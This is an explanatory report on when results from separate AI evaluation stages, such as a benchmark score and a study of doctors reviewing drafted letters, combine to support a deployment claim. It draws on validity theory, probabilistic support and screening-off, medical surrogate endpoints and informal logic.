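# Whether evaluation results from successive stages of an AI system add up to support for a final claim

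## Evaluation stages and three ways their results can relate

An evaluation of an AI system is a test or study that measures something about the system, such as how many exam questions it answers correctly or how often its users make mistakes. Developers, buyers and regulators usually combine several results, often from different teams at different times, to argue for a conclusion such as "this product is safe to use here". Each of these tests or studies is an evaluation stage. The problem is to determine when the stages together provide warrant, meaning enough evidence for the final claim and its intended use.

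Suppose a language model scores well on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions from medical exams with an agreed way of marking. A company uses the model to build a product that searches a hospital's patient records and drafts discharge letters. Doctors read and correct each draft before it goes out. The hospital's managers look at the benchmark score and a study of how well doctors catch errors, and decide to deploy the product.

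*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) starts from a chain like this and separates four objects of study: the model's answers to exam questions, the product's drafts, the letters that leave the hospital, and what happens to patients once the hospital adopts the policy. The drafts depend on the record search and the instructions given to the model as well as on the model itself. The product and the doctor produce the letters together. The benchmark score records only the exam answers. People usually move from that score to a claim about the product by using a phrase like "strong medical reasoning", which credits the model with an ability but comes with no sample of patients and no count of errors in letters.

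### Validity belongs to a claim

Psychologists and educational testers studied this problem, which they called validity, long before language models existed. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) made the central point in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." People can draw many inferences from a single test, some good and some bad. In one of their examples, most of the students who scored high on the engineering scale of a vocational interest questionnaire were in engineering careers 19 years later. This is good evidence for using that scale to predict careers, but only weak evidence for using the art or management scales, since those interests may settle later in life.

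Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), extended the idea from interpretation to action. He argued that validity applies both to what scores mean and to what that meaning implies for action, and that whether the meaning holds for other people and settings needs continuing evidence. Kane, in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), turned this into a procedure. The person who wants to use a score first writes an interpretation/use argument, which lists every inference and assumption between the test responses and the proposed use. Validation then checks whether the argument is coherent and complete and whether its steps are plausible.

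The same reasoning applies to AI with little change. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, describes a hypothetical coding benchmark whose rankings barely change between runs. Its questions come from a popular tutorial site, and the top-scoring models are the ones that had that site in their training data. The scores are reproducible, but the inference that these models can code is false.

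Validity theorists don't all accept the evidence-based definition. The Stanford chapter follows Denny Borsboom in defining validity causally: a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. *Truth and evidence in validity theory* (2013), a reply to Kane, challenges his theory with the example of eighteenth-century measurements of phlogiston, a substance that chemists then thought burning bodies released. Taken at face value, Kane's theory seems to make the interpretations of those measurements valid, although phlogiston doesn't exist. This report uses "warrant" in the evidence-based sense, so a chain of studies can fully warrant a claim that is false.

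### Whether the links form a chain

Kane also gave a rule for arguments with several steps, which Reynolds quotes: "A chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link." Strong evidence for one step does not make up for weak evidence for another, so an exam score, however high, cannot make up for a poor study of the doctors' review.

Reynolds's observation is that the rule takes for granted that the inferences form a chain, and that somebody has to establish this first. In the hospital case, suppose the exam questions hand the model every fact it needs, and suppose the review study counted only wrong doses. Then nobody has measured how often the product overlooks a drug in the patient's record. Both studies could be flawless, so that a search for the weakest link finds nothing wrong with either, while letters go out with a blood thinner missing. (Reynolds's own example has the same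 structure and concerns legal research.)

He calls the general point a non-composition principle:

$$\mathrm{Warr}(C_1) \wedge \mathrm{Warr}(C_2) \not\Rightarrow \mathrm{Warr}(C_2 \circ C_1)$$

Here $C_1$ and $C_2$ are two inferences that someone presents as adjacent steps, and $C_2 \circ C_1$ is the combined inference that runs $C_1$ and then $C_2$. $\mathrm{Warr}(C)$ means that the evidence for $C$ is enough for the declared use. The principle is that establishing warrant for each step separately does not guarantee warrant for the two steps in sequence. Many sequences may well have warrant, but someone has to show it for the sequence itself.

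A join is the place where one study's conclusion is meant to become the next study's starting point, and it can go wrong in two ways. First, the earlier study's conclusion may concern something other than what the later study starts from. The combined inference is then badly formed, like a calculation that needs metres but is given kilograms, and it needs a bridge, meaning extra evidence that links the two endpoints. Second, the endpoints may match but the support may still fail to carry across. Strictly, the formula covers only this second case, since $C_2 \circ C_1$ has to make sense before anyone can ask about its warrant.

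### Composition, convergence, replacement, or nothing

Results that people cite together may not be related as links. Reynolds distinguishes three relations between studies, and his audit procedure also allows a fourth answer, that the studies have no evidential connection.

In composition, one study's conclusion supplies a premise or a population that the next study's inference uses. For example, one study finds across a dozen products that higher exam scores go with fewer errors in draft letters. Another finds how the errors in those drafts predict the errors left after review. An inference from exam scores to errors in the final letters depends on both results, in that order.

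Convergence is a looser relation, in which separate studies bear on the same claim and none uses another's result as input. For example, an exam and long questioning by a panel of physicians could both support the claim that a model knows medicine. Such agreement can strengthen a claim, and Cronbach and Meehl held that successful predictions about very different behaviours provide stronger support than predictions about similar ones. Agreement provides weaker support when the studies share an origin, so three tests written from the same source materials should not be counted as three independent pieces of evidence.

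Convergence on one claim also does not support the next claim. Reynolds's example comes from Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2026), who gave language models psychological questionnaires designed for people. Scores on the questionnaires were related to one another roughly as the underlying theory predicts. For instance, scores for sexism and racism had a rank correlation of .47, where 1 would mean that the two put the models in exactly the same order. But the models' ranking by questionnaire score did not match their ranking by behaviour on corresponding practical tasks, and for sexism and racism the two rankings ran in opposite directions. Anyone who relied on the agreement among questionnaires to predict behaviour would have picked the wrong models.

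In replacement, direct evidence from the target setting supports the claim without the earlier result. The hospital could sample its own letters after review and count the errors. If there are few enough, this supports the hospital's claim regardless of the model's exam scores. The study would leave the benchmark's wider claim about medical ability as uncertain as before. For a narrow decision, replacement is often the better choice, as Reynolds says.

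Two results can have no evidential connection. For example, a vendor might print an exam score beside a survey in which patients liked the layout of their letters, because both sound favourable. The survey result doesn't depend on the exam result, and the two don't bear on the same claim.

"We had a good benchmark score and then validated locally" can describe any of the three relations, depending on how the local study was designed. If the hospital tries several products and checks whether their exam scores predict their error rates on the same patients, it is testing a link that could be part of a composition. If it tries only one product, the exam score is the same for every letter, so it cannot explain why some letters contain errors and others don't. The local study has then replaced the benchmark, even if the hospital's report presents it as confirmation. A quick check is to ask whether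 the final claim would still stand without the earlier study.

### What composition requires at a join

Of the three relations, composition has the strictest evidence requirements. Reynolds describes each endpoint of a study by five fields, and the two sides of a join align if they agree in all five or if separate evidence bridges the difference.

| Field | What the two sides must share | A mismatch in the hospital case |
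|---|---|---|
| Object | The same system or workflow, component by component | The bare model in one study, the product with its record search in the other |
| Population | The same rule for which cases count | Exam questions in one, patients leaving a surgical ward in the other |
| Conditions | The same prompts, tools and instructions to reviewers, or evidence that the difference is harmless | Ten minutes to check a letter in the study, two on the ward |
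| Outcome | The same measured quantity | Share of exam answers correct, against the chance of an error in a letter |
| Period | The same span of time and the same system version | A study from the spring, a product that its maker updated in the summer |

Most of these mismatches are hard to notice because different things share a name. Two studies of "the model" may have evaluated different things, and the label "medical tasks" does not specify which cases are included. Two outcomes can also differ even if they share a scale. Exam accuracy and the chance of an error both run from zero to one, but a .10 change in exam accuracy does not correspond to a fixed change in the chance of an error. Someone has to measure how the two are related, and the argument then depends on that measurement too.

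Once the endpoints align, warrant still has to pass across the join, which Reynolds calls transmission. He sets two requirements:

- The assumptions behind the two studies must be compatible, and so must their effect modifiers, the variables across whose values the relation of interest changes in strength or direction.
- Dependence between the studies, and the uncertainty in each, must carry forward into the final claim.

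The effect modifiers are easier to overlook. Doctors may catch nearly every invented fact in a draft but very few omissions. An average catch rate over both kinds of error can then be accurate for the drafts in the study but far too high for a product whose errors are mostly omissions. When the results are numbers, this becomes an exact condition on probabilities: given the state of the draft, the benchmark score must add no information about the final letter.

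Two stages that reuse the same cases, the same grader or closely related models can share a mistake, so a reader who counts them as independent will overestimate the chain's support. For example, twenty letters from one version of a product are evidence about only that one product. Uncertainty also accumulates across stages, so a final claim that starts from a rough estimate must be rough too.

Reynolds accepts that the omission problem could be called a mismatch of outcome, since "error in a draft" was too coarse a category. If omissions and inventions are recorded separately, the failure shows up in the outcome field, so the diagnosis depends on how finely the evaluator describes the endpoints. He keeps the distinction for practical use, because an evaluator with no medical knowledge can find a mismatch by comparing two written records, whereas finding an effect modifier that nobody wrote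 down takes a person who knows how doctors read letters.

### Whether this adds anything to Kane

One objection is that Kane's theory already contains all of this. An interpretation/use argument has to be coherent and complete, so anyone who wrote out the hospital's argument to that standard would have to state and support the assumption that exam performance bears on discharge letters. Reynolds concedes this and says the principle does not expose a gap in argument-based validity.

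Reynolds replies that evidence about AI comes from separate parties. A developer publishes a benchmark score, another organisation studies human review, and a third party later combines the two into an argument. The assumption that connects the two studies can then go unstated, because neither study needed it for its own conclusion. To find it, Reynolds proposes that the evaluator fill in the five fields for each study, compare them, and then ask the two questions about transmission.

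That answer seems right as far as it goes, but it turns a theoretical claim into the practical claim that evaluators who follow the routine will catch bad joins they would otherwise miss. Reynolds has no data on this yet. The results in his worked legal audit are constructed, and he proposes that someone compare evaluators' decisions with and without the audit. He also warns that an evaluator can fill in every field and still rely on poor evidence.

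The division into composition, convergence and replacement, in this form, comes from this one preprint of July 2026 and is best treated as a proposal. Its parts are much older. Cronbach and Meehl wrote in 1955 of the "chain of inference" behind a test's interpretation, and noted that when a prediction fails, any link may be at fault. Statisticians also have formal tools for related problems. Generalizability theory estimates how much scores vary with features such as the choice of items, and so how far a score generalizes beyond the test that produced it. Work on causal transportability, to which Reynolds defers wherever the final claim is causal, gives conditions under which an effect found in one population can be calculated for another. Generalizability theory comes closest to his question, but it works within a single design. When two teams have run their studies separately, neither design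 contains the comparison that would show whether the results join.

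## When support carries through an intermediate claim

Managers who combine the two hospital studies use the exam score to predict the state of the drafts, and the state of the drafts to predict the state of the letters. Whether the exam score then predicts anything about the letters is a question in probability theory that philosophers and statisticians have studied since the 1950s, nearly always using other examples.

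Write $E$ for the evidence, $M$ for the intermediate claim and $H$ for the final claim. Evidence supports a claim, in the sense that matters here, if it raises the claim's probability:

$$P(M \mid E) > P(M)$$

The left side is the probability of $M$ given $E$. Since $P(M)$ is a weighted average of $P(M \mid E)$ and $P(M \mid \neg E)$, where $\neg E$ means that $E$ is false, the condition is equivalent to $P(M \mid E) > P(M \mid \neg E)$. Evidence can support a claim in this sense without justifying belief in it, for example by raising its probability from 1% to 2%.

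### Support is not transitive

A relation is transitive if it always passes along a chain, as "taller than" does. Support is not transitive, though logical entailment is. *A weaker condition for transitivity in probabilistic support* (Roche, 2012) gives the example of drawing one card from an ordinary pack. Learning that the card is a heart raises the probability that it is red from 1/2 to 1, and learning that it is red raises the probability that it is a diamond from 1/4 to 1/2. But learning that it is a heart lowers the probability that it is a diamond from 1/4 to zero.

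Half of all red cards are diamonds, but that figure doesn't apply to the red cards the evidence picks out, which are all hearts. *Confirmation, Transitivity, and Moore* gives a less tidy example. Being an academic philosopher makes someone more likely to have a doctorate, and having a doctorate makes someone more likely to be well paid, but it doesn't follow that being an academic philosopher makes someone more likely to be well paid.

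### Reviewed drafts: a constructed example

Evaluation results can fail in the same way. Suppose some systems with high exam scores together write 100 draft letters, of which 10 contain a defect, and some systems with low exam scores together write another 100, of which 30 contain a defect. Doctors review all 200 drafts, catch 36 of the 40 defects (90%) and introduce no new ones. Anyone who combines the two results will predict that 10% of the defects survive in each group, leaving 1 defective letter from the high-scoring systems and 3 from the low-scoring ones.

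Now suppose that the low-scoring systems mostly invent facts, which doctors notice, and that the high-scoring systems mostly leave things out. The doctors catch all 30 defects from the low-scoring systems but only 6 of the 10 from the high-scoring systems. The overall catch rate is still 36 out of 40. But 4 defective letters from the high-scoring systems now get past the doctors, and none from the low-scoring systems do, so a hospital that chose a system by exam score would end up with more defective letters.

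Support is not transitive in this example. Let $E$ be "a high-scoring system wrote the draft", $M$ "the draft has no defect" and $H$ "the final letter has no defect". $E$ raises the probability of $M$ from 0.80 to 0.90, and $M$ raises the probability of $H$ from 0.98 to 1, but $E$ lowers the probability of $H$ from 0.98 to 0.96.

The catch rate of 90% is compatible with five different outcomes:

| Caught, high-scoring systems (of 10) | Caught, low-scoring systems (of 30) | Defects left, high-scoring | Defects left, low-scoring |
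|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26 | 0 | 4 |
| 9 | 27 | 1 | 3 |
| 8 | 28 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 29 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 30 | 4 | 0 |

Four defective letters remain in total in every row. A hospital that compared the joined prediction with its overall error count would therefore find an exact match, even in the bottom row, where the ranking of the systems is backwards.

Reynolds describes this failure for legal drafts, also with a catch rate of 90%, and locates it in an identity. Let $B$ be the benchmark result, $D$ the state of the draft and $Z$ the state of the final document, all for the same population of systems and requests. Then

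$$P(Z \mid B) = \sum_{d} P(Z \mid D = d, B)\, P(D = d \mid B)$$

The probability of a final outcome given a benchmark result is a sum over the possible states of the draft. Each term is the probability of that state given the benchmark result, multiplied by the probability of the outcome given both the state and the benchmark result. This formula always holds. For the high-scoring systems in the example, a draft is defective with probability 0.1 and its defect survives with probability 0.4, while a clean draft never produces a defective letter. The probability of a defective letter is therefore 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.04, which matches the 4 letters in 100.

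The review study did not measure $P(Z \mid D, B)$, however. It measured $P(Z \mid D)$, the outcome for a given state of the draft averaged over all systems, and with that quantity the sum is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. An evaluator may substitute one for the other if

$$P(Z \mid D = d, B) = P(Z \mid D = d) \quad \text{for every } d$$

This condition, called screening-off, makes precise the requirement that the benchmark score add no information once the state of the draft is known. Reynolds points out that without it, the substitution works only if the discrepancies happen to cancel in the sum, which an evaluator can rarely claim to know. They can't cancel in the hospital example, because clean drafts contribute nothing to the sum and only one term is left.

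Screening-off can fail even if every system makes the same kinds of error. Reynolds suggests that high-scoring systems may write their errors more fluently, so that reviewers trust them more. Neither the benchmark nor a pooled review study would reveal this. It can happen even when the two studies agree in all five fields of the join.

### Why support weakens along a chain

Under screening-off, support does carry through, and a short calculation gives its strength. Suppose that $M$ screens off $E$ from $H$. Then the probability of $H$ depends on $E$ only through $M$:

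$$P(H \mid E) = P(H \mid M)\,P(M \mid E) + P(H \mid \neg M)\,[1 - P(M \mid E)]$$

$$P(H \mid \neg E) = P(H \mid M)\,P(M \mid \neg E) + P(H \mid \neg M)\,[1 - P(M \mid \neg E)]$$

Subtract the second line from the first and collect terms:

$$P(H \mid E) - P(H \mid \neg E) = [P(M \mid E) - P(M \mid \neg E)] \times [P(H \mid M) - P(H \mid \neg M)]$$

If $E$ supports $M$ and $M$ supports $H$, both brackets are positive, so their product is positive and $E$ supports $H$, which proves transitivity. The product also determines the strength of the support. Suppose $M$ has probability 0.8 given $E$ and 0.4 otherwise, a difference of 0.4, and $H$ has probability 0.7 given $M$ and 0.2 otherwise, a difference of 0.5. Then $H$ has probability 0.6 given $E$ and 0.4 otherwise, a difference of 0.2, which is 0.4 × 0.5.

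Since neither bracket can exceed 1, the end-to-end difference is never larger than the difference at either link, and it is smaller than both unless one of the links is perfect. Four links with a difference of 0.5 each give an end-to-end difference of about 0.06, provided that each intermediate claim screens off everything before it. In *Probabilistic Semantics and Defaults*, Neufeld and Poole (2013) prove a related result, that under screening-off $P(H \mid E)$ is lower than $P(H \mid M)$, which they call a dilution of confirmation. This follows from the first line of the calculation, where $P(H \mid E)$ is an average of $P(H \mid M)$ and the smaller number $P(H \mid \neg M)$.

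In the hospital example, the two groups of systems differ by 0.2 in their share of clean drafts. If screening-off held, a clean draft would give a clean letter with probability 1 and a defective draft with probability 0.9, so the second difference would be 0.1. Multiplying the two differences gives a gap of 0.02 in the share of clean letters, or 99 in 100 against 97. Better review would shrink the gap further, and with perfect review the exam score would be irrelevant to the letters. The managers would also have to read many more letters to detect the two-point gap than they needed drafts to detect the twenty-point gap.

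### Weaker conditions than screening-off

Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of physics, coined the term "screening off" in *The Direction of Time*, published posthumously in 1956. Ellery Eells and Elliott Sober proved in 1983 that screening off makes probabilistic causation transitive, and Tomoji Shogenji showed the same for probabilistic support in 2003. None of them cited Reichenbach for this. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2021), in *Screening off generalized*, conjecture that Reichenbach already knew this about screening off, because he had derived a formula, equivalent to the product above, for two effects of a common cause.

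Strict equality is a lot to ask, and transitivity doesn't need it. Roche proved in 2012 that two inequalities are enough, a result that Patrick Suppes had reached in 1986 without Roche's knowledge:

$$P(H \mid M, E) \ge P(H \mid M) \quad \text{and} \quad P(H \mid \neg M, E) \ge P(H \mid \neg M)$$

Support still carries through if the evidence also affects the final claim by a route that bypasses the intermediate claim, as long as that route never lowers the final claim's probability. Suppose your daughter tells you that the neighbour has bought a Ferrari. Her report supports "it is a Ferrari", which supports "it is a sports car". Screening-off fails because, even if the car is not a Ferrari, the fact that she mistook it for one makes it more likely to be a sports car. This extra influence raises the probability of the final claim, so the support carries through. The proof is that $P(H \mid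 E)$ is an average of the two left-hand sides, so replacing them with the right-hand sides cannot raise it, and by the product rule the resulting value is still greater than $P(H)$.

The bottom row of the table fails Roche's condition. The inequality for clean drafts holds, since both sides are 1, but the inequality for defective drafts fails, because the doctors repair only 60% of those from high-scoring systems and 90% of defective drafts overall. In the top row, the doctors repair every defective draft from the high-scoring systems, so both inequalities hold even though screening-off fails. The gap between the two groups in that row is four letters in 100, twice what the joined calculation predicts.

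Roche's condition is sufficient but not necessary, as he shows with a case in which it fails and support carries anyway. To see how much failure a chain can tolerate, Atkinson and Peijnenburg adapt an identity due to Shogenji that splits the end-to-end difference into three terms:

$$P(H \mid E) - P(H \mid \neg E) = \sigma + \kappa_{M} + \kappa_{\neg M}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the product of the two link differences. The other terms measure what the evidence adds once the intermediate claim is settled:

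$$\kappa_{M} = [P(H \mid M, E) - P(H \mid M, \neg E)]\,\frac{P(M \mid E)\,P(M \mid \neg E)}{P(M)}$$

and $\kappa_{\neg M}$ is the same expression with $\neg M$ in place of $M$. Under screening-off both are zero. Under Roche's condition neither is negative. In the bottom row of the table, $\sigma$ is 0.02, $\kappa_M$ is zero, and $\kappa_{\neg M}$ is (0.6 − 1.0) × 0.1 × 0.3 / 0.2 = −0.06. The total is −0.04, which is the true gap of 96 clean letters against 100.

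The support carries through as long as the bypassing terms do not outweigh $\sigma$. Atkinson and Peijnenburg express this as a family of conditions, $\kappa_M + \kappa_{\neg M} \ge -(1-\varepsilon)\sigma$, with $\varepsilon$ anywhere between 0 and 1. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives a weaker condition, and there is no weakest one. If there were ten times as many drafts, and the doctors caught 85 of 100 defects from the high-scoring systems and 275 of 300 from the others, the condition would hold with $\varepsilon = 0.5$. Roche's condition would fail, since 85% is below the overall rate of 90%. The high-scoring systems would still have fewer defective letters, 15 to the others' 25, but their lead would be half what the joined calculation predicts.

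Roche's version seems the most useful of these for an evaluator. Calculating the bypassing terms requires knowing how the final outcome varies with the evidence, and someone who knows that doesn't need the chain. But a doctor may be able to judge, without exact figures, whether colleagues are at least as good at catching one system's errors as they are on average.

Support need not weaken as it passes through an intermediate claim if Roche's condition replaces screening-off, though the product rule might suggest otherwise. Atkinson and Peijnenburg give the example of Queen Victoria's son Leopold, who had haemophilia, a bleeding disorder whose gene sits on the X chromosome. Rupert, the son of Leopold's daughter Alice, had it too. If Alice is a carrier, with one faulty copy of the gene, her son has an even chance of the disease. If we know only that Leopold had it, Rupert's chance is slightly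 better than even, because Alice might have inherited a second faulty copy from her mother, in which case her son would certainly be ill. Leopold's illness therefore makes Rupert's more probable than Alice's being a carrier does.

The other example shows that support for a claim is not always good advice. In a British comparison of 700 operations for kidney stones, a keyhole procedure succeeded in 83% of cases and open surgery in 78%. The keyhole patients more often had small stones, which were easier to treat. So "keyhole procedure" supports "small stone", "small stone" supports "success", and "keyhole procedure" supports "success". But open surgery did better with both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). The support is useful for predicting which past operations succeeded, but it would mislead a patient choosing between the two procedures.

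### High probability is a different requirement

A manager may want to know whether the letters are good enough to send, rather than which system is better. That question concerns the level of a probability, and levels carry even less well than increases do. Suppose $P(M \mid E) = 0.7$, $P(H \mid M) = 0.7$ and $P(H \mid \neg M) = 0.1$, and let screening-off hold. Then

$$P(H \mid E) = 0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.52$$

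If the standard for acting is a probability above 0.6, each link meets it but the chain does not. Even with screening-off, the two figures of 0.7 don't determine $P(H \mid E)$, which can lie anywhere from 0.49 to 0.79 depending on how often $H$ is true when $M$ is false.

Igor Douven proved in 2011 that this problem arises for any threshold from one half upwards, and that screening-off does not remove it. Roche adds in *Transitivity and intransitivity in evidential support* that his own weaker condition does not remove it either, even when both inequalities are strict. Adding the condition that $M$ entails $H$ does remove it, because $H$ is then at least as probable as $M$ and so passes any threshold that $M$ passes.

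The hospital example has this property, because a clean draft always becomes a clean letter. Even in the bottom row of the table, 96% of the letters from high-scoring systems are clean, compared with 90% of their drafts. A manager who required 85% of letters to be clean would be right to approve those systems based on the drafts alone, but wrong to treat the same evidence as a reason to prefer them. *Confirmation, Transitivity, and Moore* illustrates the distinction with an animal at a zoo. An animal that looks like a zebra is probably a zebra, and a zebra is not a mule in disguise, so the animal is probably not a disguised mule. But its appearance makes that conclusion slightly less probable than it was before, because a disguised mule would look exactly the same.

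### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have relied on such chains for decades. A trial that waits for patients to die or fall ill takes years, so researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint that responds sooner, such as blood pressure or cholesterol. If the treatment changes the surrogate, and the surrogate is correlated with the disease, they conclude that the treatment affects the disease.

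The statistician Prentice proposed a strict standard in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). A measurement counts as a "surrogate" only if it yields a valid test of the hypothesis that the treatment has no association with the true endpoint. The working criterion for this definition is essentially screening-off, which means that once the surrogate is known, the treatment must provide no further information about the true endpoint.

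Molenberghs and colleagues (2002) note that the criterion and the definition are equivalent only for binary endpoints, those with two possible values. If a two-valued surrogate is related to the disease, the product rule implies that the treatment affects the disease exactly when it affects the surrogate, because a product is zero only if one of its factors is zero. With three values, effects can cancel. Suppose patients with high or low readings have a 20% risk of death and those in the middle have a 10% risk. A drug that moves patients from the high group to the low group changes the surrogate a great deal but does not change their risk of death, even if screening-off holds perfectly.

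The best-known failure came in the same year as Prentice's paper. People who survive a heart attack often have extra beats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and those who have many are at higher risk of sudden death. Some drugs suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing them also kept patients alive. Its patients had at least six extra beats an hour and mild or no symptoms.

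The trial tested the link from drug to surrogate in each patient before the main comparison began. The *Preliminary report* (1989) states that 2,309 patients entered an initial phase in which doctors tried them on up to three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine. Only the 1,727 whose extra beats were suppressed by a drug went on to the main comparison, where they were randomly assigned to the active drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), against 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%), a relative risk of 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests, the events the drugs were meant to prevent, totalled 33 among patients on the drugs and 9 among those on placebo.

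The investigators stopped this part of the trial. The final count was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo (Journal Watch, 1991). Moricizine continued in a second trial, CAST-II, which enrolled patients at greater risk of serious arrhythmia (*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 1992). The investigators stopped it early too, after excess deaths on the drug.

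Both links in the original argument had evidence behind them. The drugs suppressed extra beats, and patients with fewer extra beats tended to live longer. The excess deaths among patients given the drugs suggest that the drugs also caused harm by a route that the count of extra beats did not capture. This harm would be a negative bypassing term large enough to reverse the result, like the omissions in the hospital's letters. Extra beats may also be a sign of a damaged heart and not a cause of death, but that would explain only the lack of benefit, because suppressing them would then leave equal numbers of deaths in the two groups.

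The investigators advised against encainide and flecainide for patients like those in the trial, but said that nobody knew whether the result applied to other patients who might be given such drugs.

Screening-off is hard to check beforehand because, as Molenberghs and colleagues report, Prentice's criteria are not straightforward to verify. Part of the reason is that a direct check needs data on the treatment, the surrogate and the true endpoint from the same patients. Researchers who have all three can compare deaths between the groups, as CAST did, and no longer need the surrogate for that drug. The surrogate saves time only for the next drug, and there researchers must assume that screening-off holds because they believe the new drug works by the same route as the earlier ones. Similarly, a hospital that applies last year's catch rate to a new system assumes that its doctors will read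 the new system's errors as they read the old one's.

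## Testing whether the earlier result does any work

A hospital that counts the errors in its own letters may not need an exam score, even if its report to the board opens with one. Reynolds's list of audit questions includes "Would the downstream claim be supported if the upstream study didn't exist?" If the answer is yes, Reynolds writes, the relation may be replacement or convergence rather than composition. An auditor can usually apply this removal test without new data, by rereading the argument with one study crossed out.

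The variation test, a companion to the previous one, checks whether the conclusion would change if the earlier result had been different. Suppose the model had scored 60% on the medical exam instead of 90%. If the hospital would have reached the same view of the model's letters, the score played no part in that view. This test is harder to apply, because someone has to know what letters from lower-scoring models look like.

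One frozen system, meaning a product whose model, record search and instructions all stay fixed, cannot provide that knowledge. All the letters from such a product carry the same exam score. The usual estimate of how errors change with the score is

$$\text{slope} = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}$$

where $x_i$ is the exam score attached to letter $i$, $y_i$ is its number of errors, and the bars mark averages. Every $x_i$ equals $\bar{x}$, so the formula gives zero divided by zero, and more letters won't change that. Reynolds warns that fitting one system's score to hundreds of rows "manufactures a sample size by repeating a constant". The sample size for this question is the number of distinct systems. A hospital that tried five products on the same patients would have five data points, whether it read 50 letters from each or 500. If all five products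 scored between 97% and 99% on the exam, it would still learn very little.

Evaluators sometimes hold the earlier result fixed. *MetaRigor* (2026) describes tests of a system that automates meta-analysis, the pooling of results from many separate studies. Each stage of the system receives fixed inputs instead of the previous stage's output, so any mistakes are its own. For example, the stage that decides how far to downgrade a body of evidence starts from ratings of the studies' risk of bias, which the testers supply. This design doesn't measure how much worse the downgrading gets when the ratings are wrong.

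The result of the variation test also depends on how precise the conclusion is. *What Does an Evaluation License?* (2026) recomputes claims from stored AI evaluation results under every reading of the scoring rule that its authors considered admissible. Some detailed claims changed while the overall winner stayed the same. In three audits, chosen deliberately rather than at random, 13 of the 15 pairwise comparisons that had a definite answer still had one after the recomputation.

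### The three relations in numbers

Let $H$ be the claim that fewer than 2% of the hospital's letters contain a serious error, and suppose its probability before any study is 0.5. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, the probability of the result if $H$ is true divided by its probability if $H$ is false. Multiplying the odds on $H$ by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 3 turns even odds into 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75.

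For convergence, suppose the hospital first reviews complaints about its letters and finds few (likelihood ratio 3), then checks a sample of letters and finds few errors (likelihood ratio 4). If the two studies' errors are independent, the ratios multiply to 12, and the probability of $H$ rises to 12/13, or 0.92. Without the complaints review, it would be 4/5, or 0.80.

As an example of replacement, suppose the earlier result is an exam score with no known relation to errors in letters, so its ratio is 1. The sample of letters then gives 0.80 with or without the exam score.

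For composition, let $M$ be the claim that the product's drafts are good, also with a starting probability of 0.5. An earlier result raises $M$ to 0.9. A later study finds that $P(H \mid M) = 0.9$ and $P(H \mid \neg M) = 0.1$. If $M$ screens off the earlier result from $H$, then

$$P(H) = 0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

Without the earlier result, $M$ and $H$ both return to 0.5. $H$ also stays at 0.5 without the later study, because nobody knows how the drafts relate to the letters.

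The last column of the table assumes that an unfavourable earlier result would be as strong as the favourable one. The complaints review would then have a ratio of 1/3, and the earlier result in the chain would put $M$ at 0.1.

| Relation | Both studies | Without the earlier study | Without the later study | Earlier result reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
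| Replacement | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Composition | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

If the hospital acts on any probability above 0.75, the removal test gives the same answer for convergence and replacement, because the probability of $H$ without the earlier study is 0.80 in both cases. Reynolds therefore says only that a "yes" may mean either. Reversing the earlier result distinguishes them, because the probability then falls to 0.57 under convergence but doesn't change under replacement.

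The removal test's result also depends on the hospital's standard. If the hospital required a probability of 0.9, the claim in the convergent case would fail without the complaints review. The test would then return "no" and suggest composition, even though neither study uses the other's result. Removing each study in turn and noting how far the probability falls is safer than asking only whether the claim survives.

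### Serial, linked and convergent arguments

Philosophers in the field of informal logic have argued over very similar tests for decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* describes the field as an attempt to build a logic for real-life arguments, such as those in public debate, law and medicine. Textbooks in the field diagram arguments and distinguish several structures. Douglas Walton's *Argument Structure* (1996) gives standard definitions of them, and Goddu's *Walton on Argument Structure* (2007) examines the book closely. In a serial argument, the conclusion of one step is a premise of the next. In a linked argument, the premises work together to support the conclusion. In a convergent argument, each premise is an independent reason for the conclusion.

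Composition is both serial and linked. It is serial because the exam score supports "the drafts are good", which then becomes a premise in the argument about the letters. It is linked because that premise and the review study's finding about what happens to good drafts support the conclusion only together. Convergence corresponds to the convergent structure. Replacement has no name in this scheme, where the exam score would just be a premise that gives no support.

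Informal logicians agree about serial structure but have difficulty telling linked premises from convergent ones. *Argument Structure And Disciplinary Perspective* (1998) repeats an old intuition that removing a linked premise leaves a gap in the argument. Walton collected five ways to make this precise. In four of them, the analyst either supposes that one premise is false or suspends it, treating it as neither true nor false. Two of these tests count the premises as linked if the conclusion then has no support, and the other two if it has insufficient support. In the fifth, premises are linked if they give much more support together than each gives separately.

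The removal test is close to suspending a premise and checking whether the remaining support is insufficient, while the variation test is close to supposing the premise false. The two tests can give different results. In the convergent row of the table, suspending the earlier result leaves 0.80 and reversing it leaves 0.57, so a hospital with a standard of 0.75 would call the studies convergent by the removal test but linked by the variation test.

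Yu and Zenker (2022), in *Identifying Linked and Convergent Argument Structures*, show how easily such tests go wrong. In one of their examples, a man's wet swimming suit and plastered-down hair are given as reasons to conclude that he has been swimming. Most analysts would call this argument convergent, since each sign is a reason by itself. But Stephen Thomas proposed that premises are linked if removing one weakens the support, and that test would count the swimming argument and nearly every pair of useful studies as linked.

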